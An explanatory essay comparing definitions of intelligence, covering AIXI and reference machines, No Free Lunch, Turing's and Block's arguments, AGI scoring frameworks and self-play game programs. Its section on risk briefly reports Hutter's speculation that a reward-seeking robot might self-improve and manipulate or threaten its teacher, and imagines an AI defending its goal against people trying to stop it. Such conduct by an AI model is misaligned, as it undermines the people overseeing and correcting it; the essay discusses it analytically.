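Suppose only two programs remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter program is four times as likely, which gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Going left would earn 0.5 if the shorter program is the true one and nothing if the longer one is. Going right would earn 0.3 if the shorter program is the true one and 1 if the longer one is. AIXI averages over both programs, so the expected reward is 0.40 for left and 0.44 for right. It therefore goes right, even though left would earn more under the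 shorter program.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to work out which of infinitely many programs fit the past, and some of those programs never finish. Even without that problem, planning over a whole lifetime would take an impossible amount of computation. Hutter regards AIXI as a gold standard for designing practical programs, and researchers have built cruder agents based on the same design. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned to play noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

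### Changing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter measure program length on one idealised computer, which they call the reference machine. Changing the machine, like changing the programming language, shifts each environment's complexity by only a limited number of bits. But an environment's weight falls exponentially as its complexity rises, so a few extra bits can divide the weight by a hundred.

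In the example above, the generalist won because the maze was simpler than the card game. On a machine with the card game built in, the card game might have a complexity of 3 bits and the maze 10, which would reverse the ranking of the two agents.

| Reference machine | Card game | Maze | Specialist's total | Generalist's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 bits | 3 bits | 0.001 | 0.076 |
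| Card game built in | 3 bits | 10 bits | 0.125 | 0.076 |
| Card game slightly simpler | 3 bits | 4 bits | 0.125 | 0.113 |

A difference of one bit in the specialist's favour is enough. Neither agent has changed, and neither has its performance in either environment.

Legg and Hutter knew about this in 2007 and suggested choosing a very simple reference machine. They expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) describes his result that, for any single environment, there is a reference machine on which every agent's score is half its value in that environment, plus an amount that can be made arbitrarily small. If the choice of machine is unrestricted, a test of universal intelligence can therefore become a test of one video game.

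The most damaging results came from Hutter himself, in a paper with Leike. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines what happens to AIXI when it uses a bad reference machine. The reference machine determines AIXI's prior, which is the probability AIXI assigns to each environment before it has observed anything.

"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" gives the example of a universal Turing machine that gives AIXI a "dogmatic" prior. The prior can be built around any policy that a program could follow, such as always turning left. It puts nearly all its weight on a world that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps turning left, but gives no reward ever again after the first right turn. AIXI will turn right only if it expects almost no reward from turning left. While it keeps turning left, it can't learn that this belief is wrong, because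 the dangerous world looks exactly like the normal one.

The same prior could make AIXI worse than chance at a simple task. Suppose AIXI has to predict a string of binary digits and gets a reward for each correct prediction. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third digit right, AIXI will follow it and score 1/3, while coin-tossing would score 1/2. (The trick fails if AIXI cares only about the next reward, since no threat about the future can then deter it.)

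In another example, AIXI runs for a fixed number of rounds, and the machine in effect rewires AIXI's controls at random. For every world in which pressing a button brings a reward, there is an equally likely world in which not pressing it does, so no action is better than any other.

AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only if the test uses the same machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter prove that on another machine, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also prove that any policy a program can follow, including doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the highest possible on some machine. They conclude that the measure is subjective and that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

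AIXI had another claim to be the best, which did not depend on the reference machine. Hutter had shown in 2002 that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every agent, even one that never moves, is Pareto optimal if the environments include all the computable ones. Any rival that supposedly beats an agent must at some point act differently from it. There is a computable environment that leads both to that point, then rewards the agent's choice for ever and punishes the rival's. The rival does worse there, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

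### What survives

Leike and Hutter still allow that AIXI may serve as a gold standard, and some of its good properties hold on any machine. For example, AIXI learns to predict the consequences of the actions it takes, though it may never learn the consequences of those it avoids. The trouble thus comes partly from a lack of exploration, and agents that explore more can overcome a bad prior. Tor Lattimore designed one, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whatever machine it starts from. But to explore this much, the agent must try actions that it has good reason to think disastrous. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as doing the best possible from then on.

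The other remedy would be to find a reference machine that everyone could accept as natural. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by comparing how easily machines can simulate each other. He hoped that a process of jumping from machine to machine, in which easier simulations were more likely, would settle into a stable pattern that favoured the natural machines, but he proved that no such pattern exists.

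Another proposal is to accept only machines that can translate to and from some standard machine with a short program. But someone still has to choose the standard. The requirement also gives limited protection, because a bad machine can meet it. By Leike and Hutter's figures, a dogmatic machine that keeps AIXI to its dogma whenever AIXI expects a reward above 0.01 needs at most seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The translation in the other direction is also short if the dogma is simple. Nobody has a definition of "natural" that would exclude Leike and Hutter's two bad machines, though they call both unnatural and few people would disagree.

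In practice, the choice may matter less than these results suggest. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that a real program can take. They took a programming language with eight symbols, added an instruction that produces random symbols, and generated environments as random programs in that language. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate their complexity. They discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

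Legg and Veness tried the test on several learning programs, mostly with samples of 10,000 environments. Over runs of 100,000 rounds, the programs ranked in the order that researchers would expect. The random agent scored lowest. An agent that tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations scored higher. Three versions of a standard learning method scored higher still, with the more sophisticated versions ahead, and the approximation to AIXI scored highest. The order stayed much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or the layout of the input.

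But those were small changes to a single language, and Legg and Veness describe their work as one data point. They explain that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents that are good at logic. They suggest that a complex machine resembling the real world might be the best choice if someone could build it, because the test would then give each challenge the weight it has in reality. The results would be more useful, but the measure would be less universal because it would test how well agents do in our world.

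Shorter runs changed the position of only one agent, the approximation to AIXI. It builds a complicated model of its environment, which seems to make it the slowest agent to learn but the strongest in the end. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do equally well on short runs, but failed. So even on a test of success, the ranking depended on how much experience the agents got, which Chollet includes in his formula and Legg and Hutter leave out of theirs.

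### Whether simple worlds are more likely

The reference machine matters because simple environments get more weight. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but question this weighting. They know of no serious reason to believe that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. People also disagree widely about what counts as simple, and science finds both simple and complex things, from particles to galaxies and from molecules to mammals.

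They accept that simplicity can be useful in machine learning, because a program that looks for simple rules may need less computation or make better predictions on new data. These benefits may make it sensible for an agent to favour simple explanations, but they do not show that the world it lives in is simple.

Decision theory offers ways to choose without putting probabilities on environments, so they don't require a reference machine. The maximin rule picks the option with the best worst-case result. The minimax-regret rule picks the option that could fall least far short of the best one available. Both favour the generalist in the example of the card game and the maze. The generalist's worst result is 0.6, against 0 for the specialist, and its largest shortfall is 0.4, against 0.6 for the specialist.

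These rules cannot rank agents when the set includes every computable environment. In one of them, the reward is always zero, so every agent has the same worst case. In others, the agent gets the full reward only if it starts with one particular sequence of moves. For any policy, there is a sequence long enough that the agent will almost certainly miss it, so every agent can fall short by nearly the full reward. Someone has to narrow the set before the rules can be used. Dominitz and Manski think that choosing this narrower set is the part that takes intelligence. On their view, an intelligent decision-maker considers a realistic range of possibilities, which ignores neither real dangers nor reliable knowledge. They admit that "realistic" is vague. Their objection removes the need to weight environments, but someone must still decide which environments to consider.

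### An ideal learner at the wheel

An agent can use knowledge of the world to narrow the possibilities, but AIXI starts with almost no such knowledge. Hibbard observes that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. By 2014, Google's self-driving cars had covered 700,000 miles without an accident. Their engineers had supplied maps, supervised the cars' training to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, and specified how to respond to them. AIXI would have to discover by experiment that hitting a pedestrian is bad. Hibbard adds that the Google system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

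Hutter similarly argues that a robot with an AIXI brain would have to learn to see, move and speak from scratch, and would run out of battery without a teacher to guide it at first. He compares the robot to the young of higher animals, which need a long period of care because they have few innate skills but a great capacity to learn.

Neither Legg and Hutter nor Chollet would give the car a high score. For Legg and Hutter, it succeeds in too few environments, and driving gets very little weight because it is complex. For Chollet, its engineers supplied most of the solution. But a passenger would choose the car over AIXI. Both definitions are meant to measure something broader than driving, so this doesn't refute them. It does show that even the highest possible intelligence score doesn't guarantee better performance in the environment where someone wants to use the system.

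### Can intelligence be universal?

There is a more general argument that no agent can be good at everything. In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the No Free Lunch theorem, which states that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is given equal weight.

If an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary string and has to guess the third, and all eight possible strings are weighted equally, any guess is right half the time. After 00, for example, the string is equally likely to be 000 or 001. The cleverest predictor therefore does no better than one that always guesses 1. Some critics have concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

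Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem assumes equal weights, unlike their measure. If 000 is more likely than 001 because it is simpler, then guessing 0 after 00 is better than guessing 1. This answers the objection, but it also means that a clever agent's whole advantage comes from the weights, which depend on the reference machine. With a machine that made 001 simpler than 000, guessing 1 would be better.

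Chollet's restriction to human tasks avoids the theorem in a similar way. Both definitions give some tasks more weight than others, but Legg and Hutter derive the weights from an abstract machine, while Chollet bases them on human life.

This may make a large difference to people's scores. Legg and Hutter suspect that people might not score especially well on universal intelligence, because so much of the human brain specialises in processing sensory input. There is a little evidence for this. Legg and Veness describe an experiment by other researchers in which people did no better than a simple learning program in the same small artificial environments. Legg and Veness think the environments had the kind of random structure that suits algorithms. That is reasonable, but random structure is no reason to exclude an environment from a measure that is supposed to cover all of them.

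In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, said in an interview that it does not, because human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on social media that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that, under the No Free Lunch theorem, every finite system must specialise to some extent. But he argued that brains and large AI models are general in the sense that they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He granted that a person with an endless supply of pens and paper could carry out any computation, but said that people would be hopelessly inefficient at most computations.

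LeCun was right that much of this was about words, but the words stood for different measures. Hassabis was talking about what a system could eventually learn, and LeCun about what it could learn with realistic resources. Legg and Hutter's measure falls in between. The environment waits while the agent thinks, so a person could spend a century on each move without losing reward, but would still lose reward by needing many rounds of experience to learn the rules.

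### The definitions in arguments about risk

People who warn about the risks of AI usually define intelligence as success too, but they mean success at the agent's own goals. Bostrom, for example, defines it as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Both definitions describe instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to given goals, whether or not those goals are sensible. Critics have asked whether the rest of the argument about AI risk relies on the same kind of intelligence.

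Unlike these definitions, Legg and Hutter's measure tests an agent by offering rewards, so it works only for an agent that wants them. Bostrom's AI that cares only about counting grains of sand might ignore the rewards and get a very low score, however good it was at planning. The score would not measure how well the AI could defend its sand-counting against people who wanted to stop it.

An agent that does want rewards could also be dangerous. Hutter thinks his imaginary robot, if released into society, would probably improve itself to collect more reward, and might also get more by manipulating or threatening its teacher. He stresses that questions about how it would behave are mostly unexplored, and that the answers probably depend on how people raise it.

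Defining intelligence by an agent's own goals creates a different problem, because some goals are easy. An agent that wants only to sit still can succeed completely and show no intelligence at all. Some allowance for difficulty is necessary, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI, proposed one in 2008. He ranks all the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and asks what share of them are at least as good as the one it brings about. The smaller the share, the greater the agent's optimisation power, which he measures in bits:

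optimisation power = log₂ (all possible outcomes / outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a burglar wants to leave the dial of a safe on the one setting in 1,024 that opens it. If the burglar succeeds, only one outcome in 1,024 is as good, which is 10 bits of optimisation because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. If two settings would open the safe, it is 9 bits. The agent that wants to sit still gets hardly any bits if most possible outcomes would leave it sitting there.

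The result depends on how one counts the outcomes. If the only outcomes are "open" and "shut", opening the same safe is worth just 1 bit. This choice affects the result in much the same way as the choice of reference machine does for Legg and Hutter. The observer also has to know what the agent wants, because any outcome could count as the best one for an agent that wanted it.

Yudkowsky measures intelligence by dividing an agent's optimisation power by the resources it used, and he also requires that the agent be able to optimise in many different domains. If one burglar opens the safe in 10 tries and another takes 500, both achieve 10 bits, but the quicker burglar achieves 1 bit per try and the slower one 0.02. Yudkowsky's account starts from success at goals, but it ends up treating intelligence as a ratio, as Chollet's does.

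However, Yudkowsky's ratio divides by resources such as time and computing power, while Chollet's divides by information, including what the agent knew beforehand. If a third burglar finds the combination on a piece of paper and opens the safe on the first try, Yudkowsky's ratio is 10 bits for a single try, the best result of the three. Chollet would give this burglar almost no credit, because the answer was on the paper.

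## Intelligence as what a system can do

Many researchers define intelligence by what a system can do, regardless of how it works or how it acquired the ability. A system affects the world through its actions, so predicting its effects requires knowing what it can do. An attack does the same damage however the system learned to carry it out. Outsiders can also observe a system's performance, but often can't find out what data a company trained it on. And judging by results doesn't assume that a machine must work the way people do.

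Legg and Hutter also judge intelligence by results, but across every environment that a computer could simulate. Most other performance-based definitions compare machines with people on tasks that people do.

### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a question about a party game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version most people know today, the interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person.

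Typing hides the players' bodies and voices, so a machine isn't at a disadvantage for not looking or sounding human. The interrogator can still ask about almost anything. In Turing's sample questions and answers, the respondent declines to write a sonnet, takes 30 seconds over a sum and gets it wrong by 100, and then solves a chess problem. A person could easily make that mistake, and the interrogator would be able to identify a machine that never did.

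Turing saw that the imitation game could be unfair, because a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose. He called this objection very strong but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. Losing the game therefore proves little about a machine, though winning still counts in its favour.

Block later described this as a behaviourist definition of intelligence, in an essay that MIT's *24.09x Minds and Machines* (2015) reproduces. But Turing offered no definition. He wanted to replace the original question, which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with a clearer one.

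Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines took longer than that, but they have since done much better than he predicted. In March 2025, researchers at the University of California San Diego found that judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the actual humans for human, as Erika Johnson reports in an article for the university.

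### Block's machine

A judge's verdict may depend more on the judge than on the machine. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) describes a program of about 200 lines by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges can also be too strict and mark down an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

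Block wanted to refute the best version of the behavioural account, so he first repaired it. He dropped the judge and supposed that someone could define a "sensible" reply. A system then has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". The ability must extend to questions that nobody happens to ask. People who are paralysed or who prefer to act stupid still qualify, because they have the ability even if they don't use it.

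The repaired version withstands an objection that defeats behavioural accounts of pain, namely that an actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any. It is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly on every subject without being intelligent.

Block's answer was a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a table. Suppose programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Chollet's lookup table has to apply its entries to similar situations, but Block's already contains every case. The machine always answers sensibly, but it only searches a list, so any intelligence its answers show is the programmers'.

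Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. He doesn't require it to work like a human brain. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, and psychologists then found that their minds ran on quite different principles, he thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His argument is therefore compatible with a functional account, which defines intelligence by the role that internal processes play in producing performance, whatever they are made of. Such an account can accept the Martians and still reject the table. (Block himself had doubts about functional accounts of the mind, for other reasons.)

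The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge can choose from only 1,000 remarks at each turn, and the conversation lasts 20 turns. A sensible reply depends on everything the judge has said so far, so the table needs a separate entry for every possible sequence of remarks. The twentieth turn alone requires 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, while the Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms. Any real system that can hold such a conversation must therefore be far smaller than the table, which is possible only if it uses patterns in language and in the world. On this argument, good behaviour over a large enough range is strong evidence that a system is doing more than looking things up.

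The philosopher Tim Maudlin considers the table's size "beside the point". In a discussion on the philosophy site Daily Nous, under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026), he argues that once we know an unintelligent system could produce the right behaviour, how big it has to be is an open question. He adds that large language models have shown it can be much smaller than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which his opponents deny. We know that the table only looks things up, so it is a clear case of an unintelligent system in a way that language models are not.

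Block's defenders can still argue that intelligent behaviour differs from intelligence, since two systems could behave identically while only one was intelligent, whatever the size of the table. Their opponents can reply that among systems anyone could build, wide-ranging success is good evidence of processing that generalises, although it doesn't show what kind of processing it is. That evidence is weaker when the test is narrower, because a table covering a fixed quiz of 10,000 questions needs only 10,000 entries, while one covering every conversation is impossible.

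### Levels and faculties

Most modern performance-based definitions use a list of abilities instead of a conversation. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is the most demanding, because it requires a system to far exceed people in virtually every domain. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. The definition sets no condition on how a system acquires its abilities.

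Researchers call machines nearer the human level artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 and that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel. The book's definition included the ability to learn to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was created. Many later definitions put less emphasis on learning.

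In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called *Levels of AGI*. It rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. A general system is "competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th, and "superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note that the Go program AlphaGo counts as virtuoso but narrow, while the best systems of 2024 were general but only "emerging", the level below competent. The grid separates performance from generality, which a single score would combine, and it doesn't rank these systems by intelligence.

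Morris and colleagues care about what a system can do, not how it does it, but they include learning new skills among the tasks a general system should manage. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the grid allows only two grades of generality, narrow and general. They propose five, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied those tasks are, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) explains.

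Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, have since developed the approach further. They divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving people and AI systems the same tests under the same conditions and reporting how a system compares with people on each faculty. They recommend keeping the tests private and having an independent party check the results.

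The result depends on which people the system has to beat. Morris and colleagues chose skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues chose a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A program could translate better than nearly everyone in such a sample but still worse than most translators.

A system's measured intelligence also depends on what counts as part of the system. Companies give their models search engines, calculators and other software, which can raise their scores. Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting a model with its tools is like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They still prefer to test the whole system, because that is what people will use. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict effects on the world, but it means that a company can make its system "more intelligent" without changing the model.

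### Scoring ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It scores an AI on ten abilities, each worth 10%, and 100% means AGI. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. The paper scores two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

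| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as the ability to continually learn new information. They tested this with questions such as whether a model could recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation. The only other item that directly tests learning from feedback, called adaptation, is worth 1%, and GPT-5 got no marks for that either.

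A system that scored zero on both could still reach 89%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, saying that a system with 90% and no long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total. They also describe their equal weights as one choice among many. If long-term storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would drop from 57% to about 32%. They compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest part. Taken literally, the comparison suggests using the lowest of the ten scores as the overall score, which would give GPT-5 zero.

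It is also unclear whether Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is based purely on performance. They criticise "capability contortions", in which a system uses one ability to cover for the lack of another. For example, a model with no long-term memory can reread a whole set of documents every time it answers. On a strictly behavioural account, this doesn't matter if the answers are equally good. They object that rereading takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task requires weeks of accumulated knowledge. They therefore predict worse performance on longer tasks, so a better list of tasks would catch the weakness without anyone looking inside the system.

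*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits the definition with fixing its list of ten domains in advance. Psychologists drew up the list before anyone tested these models, so a developer can't drop the domains on which its system does badly. But the paper points out that breadth here means covering several domains, not coping with unfamiliar conditions. It also finds the definition unclear on whether a system that performs well only when someone prompts it would pass.

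Hendrycks and colleagues define dangerous kinds of AI separately from their score. "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could attack power grids or financial systems. Either might arrive before AGI, so a system could score well below 100% and already be very dangerous.

### The claim that AGI is here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth across subjects such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for more than superficial competence in each.

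As Johnson recounts, they sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert work, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the best language models have reached the first two, and that requiring the third would exclude nearly every human. They note that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and argue that we should judge machines the same way.

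Some critics replied that the comment applies its definition inconsistently. The comment dismisses the demand for a body as a human bias and observes that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence. But in the Daily Nous discussion, Daniel Story points out that the definition refers to what humans can do. If controlling a body is one of our cognitive abilities, a system that can't do it lacks one of the abilities the definition covers. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment moves from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the terms meant the same thing.

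Maudlin rejects the comparison with other people. When we infer that a stranger is intelligent, he says, we also know that the stranger has a human brain, and ignoring this would throw away evidence. Similarly, a glance is enough to recognise fruit in a grocery store, but not if we know that many people have been making convincing imitations. In a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci likewise denies that minds and language models are directly comparable. These objections justify examining machines more closely than people, but they don't show what the closer examination would find.

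Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), argue that companies can train systems for particular tests, and that the good scores may disappear when conditions change slightly. They also argue that different processes can produce similar behaviour. In an experiment they cite, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources and often reached the same verdicts. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people tended to hedge or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers.

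They present this as a case against judging intelligence by behaviour. But giving a confident answer where a person would hedge is a difference in behaviour, and the experimenters found it by testing a wider range of cases. They also appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the original standard for AGI, although that definition is based only on results. Their evidence supports testing more widely and in less familiar conditions, which someone who defines intelligence by performance could accept.

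Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the comment's claim to functionalism. But the comment's argument seems closer to a behavioural account. It even treats having a model of the world as just the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A functional account would also depend on how the system makes the prediction, and would at least have to rule out a system that looks up its answers in a table.

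Eddy Chen and colleagues disagree with Chollet most sharply over learning. They accept that language models need far more examples than children do, but deny that this necessarily makes the models less intelligent. They say that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard is just as good a player as one who took a year. The two are equally skilled at chess, but this shows that they are equally intelligent only to someone who already equates intelligence with skill. If both took up a new game, most people would expect the quicker learner to master it first, and on Chollet's definition that is a difference in intelligence.

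### When developers know the list

A long list of skills is still much better evidence than a single one. Engineers can build a program for one task by hand, as they did for chess, but doing the same for mathematics, translation, law and many other subjects takes far more work. If a system can do all of them, the most likely explanation is that it learned many of them by a general method. The argument about Block's table applies the same reasoning on a larger scale, where success over a wide range rules out the crudest ways of achieving it.

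The argument weakens when the list of questions is fixed and developers know it, because a table then needs only one entry per question. Hernández-Orallo's "big-switch" robot works the same way, but stores a whole skill for each task.

Private tests prevent a system from memorising the answers. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but different ones. But developers who know what type of question to expect can still prepare for it. One of the examples Hendrycks and colleagues give for adaptation is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, from being told "right" or "wrong". The rule then changes without warning. Someone new to the test must learn as they go, but a developer could train a system on millions of practice rounds, with new cards each time,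 until it had a reliable routine for this game. The system would then pass a private version of the test without having become any better at adapting to anything else.

So including learning, as all three lists do in some form, helps only if the system has to learn something new. Burnell and colleagues say that the lack of good tests of learning is among the largest gaps in existing benchmarks. A tester could recover some of the openness of Turing's game by inventing tasks after the developers have finished, when they can no longer prepare for them. But each task works only until the developers find out about it.

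## Whether superhuman game players are intelligent

A board game is an extreme case of a test that developers can prepare for, because its rules are public and never change. Programs have beaten the best human players at chess since 1997 and at Go since 2016. Whether these programs are intelligent depends partly on how they win, and their methods have changed a great deal.

### From hand-built knowledge to learned rules

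Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on knowledge that people had put into it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the design through Stockfish, a later champion built along similar lines. Such a program chooses a move in three steps:

1. It looks ahead through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on.
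2. Where it stops, it scores the position with a formula. The formula adds up features that experts chose, such as the value of the pieces and the safety of the king, each with its own weight.
3. It works backwards, assuming that each player will choose the best move available, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

Stockfish also has a book of opening moves and, for endings with six or sometimes seven pieces, a table of perfect moves, so in those endings it is a lookup table.

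AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks that had first trained on human games. Its developers at DeepMind then did away with the human games. Their program AlphaZero starts with the rules and a network that takes in a position and produces two things: a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. It learns by playing against itself:

1. The network's numbers start out random, so its judgements are worthless at first.
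2. Before each move, the program follows 800 lines of play from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have turned out well so far and that it has not tried much. It then chooses a move according to how often it tried each one.
3. After the game, it adjusts the network to bring the forecasts closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the choices that the search arrived at.
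4. The adjusted network guides the next games.

The search corrects the network's initial estimates, and the network learns from the corrections, which improves the next search. AlphaZero can therefore be very selective about which positions it examines. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, and still won 28 of their 100 games and drew the rest. In a 1,000-game match, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six, according to Scientific American.

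AlphaZero needs the rules to work out where each simulated move would lead. Its successor, MuZero, learns to predict this. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the program's three parts. The first turns the program's input into an internal summary. The second takes that summary and a possible move and predicts the next summary and any points scored. The third uses a summary to predict good moves and the likely result. The summaries only have to support these predictions, so they need not contain enough detail to redraw the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a record on a collection of 57 Atari video games. It still gets a list of the legal moves in the real position, but not in the positions it simulates.

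### How much practice they needed

AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. It trained this quickly because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips played the games while another 64 trained the network. A single chip would have needed more than 19 years to play the Go games.

Someone who played ten games a day for 50 years would play about 180,000 games. That is probably more than any professional plays, yet AlphaZero played over 100 times that many games of Go and about 240 times that many games of chess.

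Chollet reports that OpenAI Five, which plays the five-a-side video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. A person who played eight hours a day for ten years would have a little over three. Even then, the program could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. It beat top players, but when OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. By OpenAI's count, the program still won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. But it did not learn between games, so anyone who found a weakness could use it again.

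Later programs have needed much less practice, at least in simpler games. MuZero saw 20 billion frames of each Atari game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A version that searched old games again with its improved network got good results from 200 million frames, or about 39 days. In 2021, Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*. It adds to MuZero's training by teaching the program to make its predicted summary of the next moment match the one it forms when that moment arrives. This lets it learn from every frame, even when no points are scored. After two hours of play per game, it averaged nearly twice the score of human testers, who had also practised for about two hours. A few very high scores raised that average, and on the median game it was only slightly ahead. A 2024 successor, EfficientZero V2, extended the method to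 simulated robots and did better than a leading rival, DreamerV3, on 50 of 66 tasks.

EfficientZero is about as sample-efficient as the human testers. But the testers had a lifetime of experience with ladders, keys and things that chase them, so EfficientZero might score higher on Chollet's measure, which also accounts for priors.

### Practice or thought

These comparisons treat AlphaZero's games against itself as experience, which is questionable because AlphaZero cannot learn anything from them that doesn't already follow from the rules. If a person who knew the rules of Go worked out good moves in their head, we would call it thinking. In Legg and Hutter's framework, the environment waits for the agent's move, so a program that knew the rules could simulate all 21 million games before its first real move without losing any reward.

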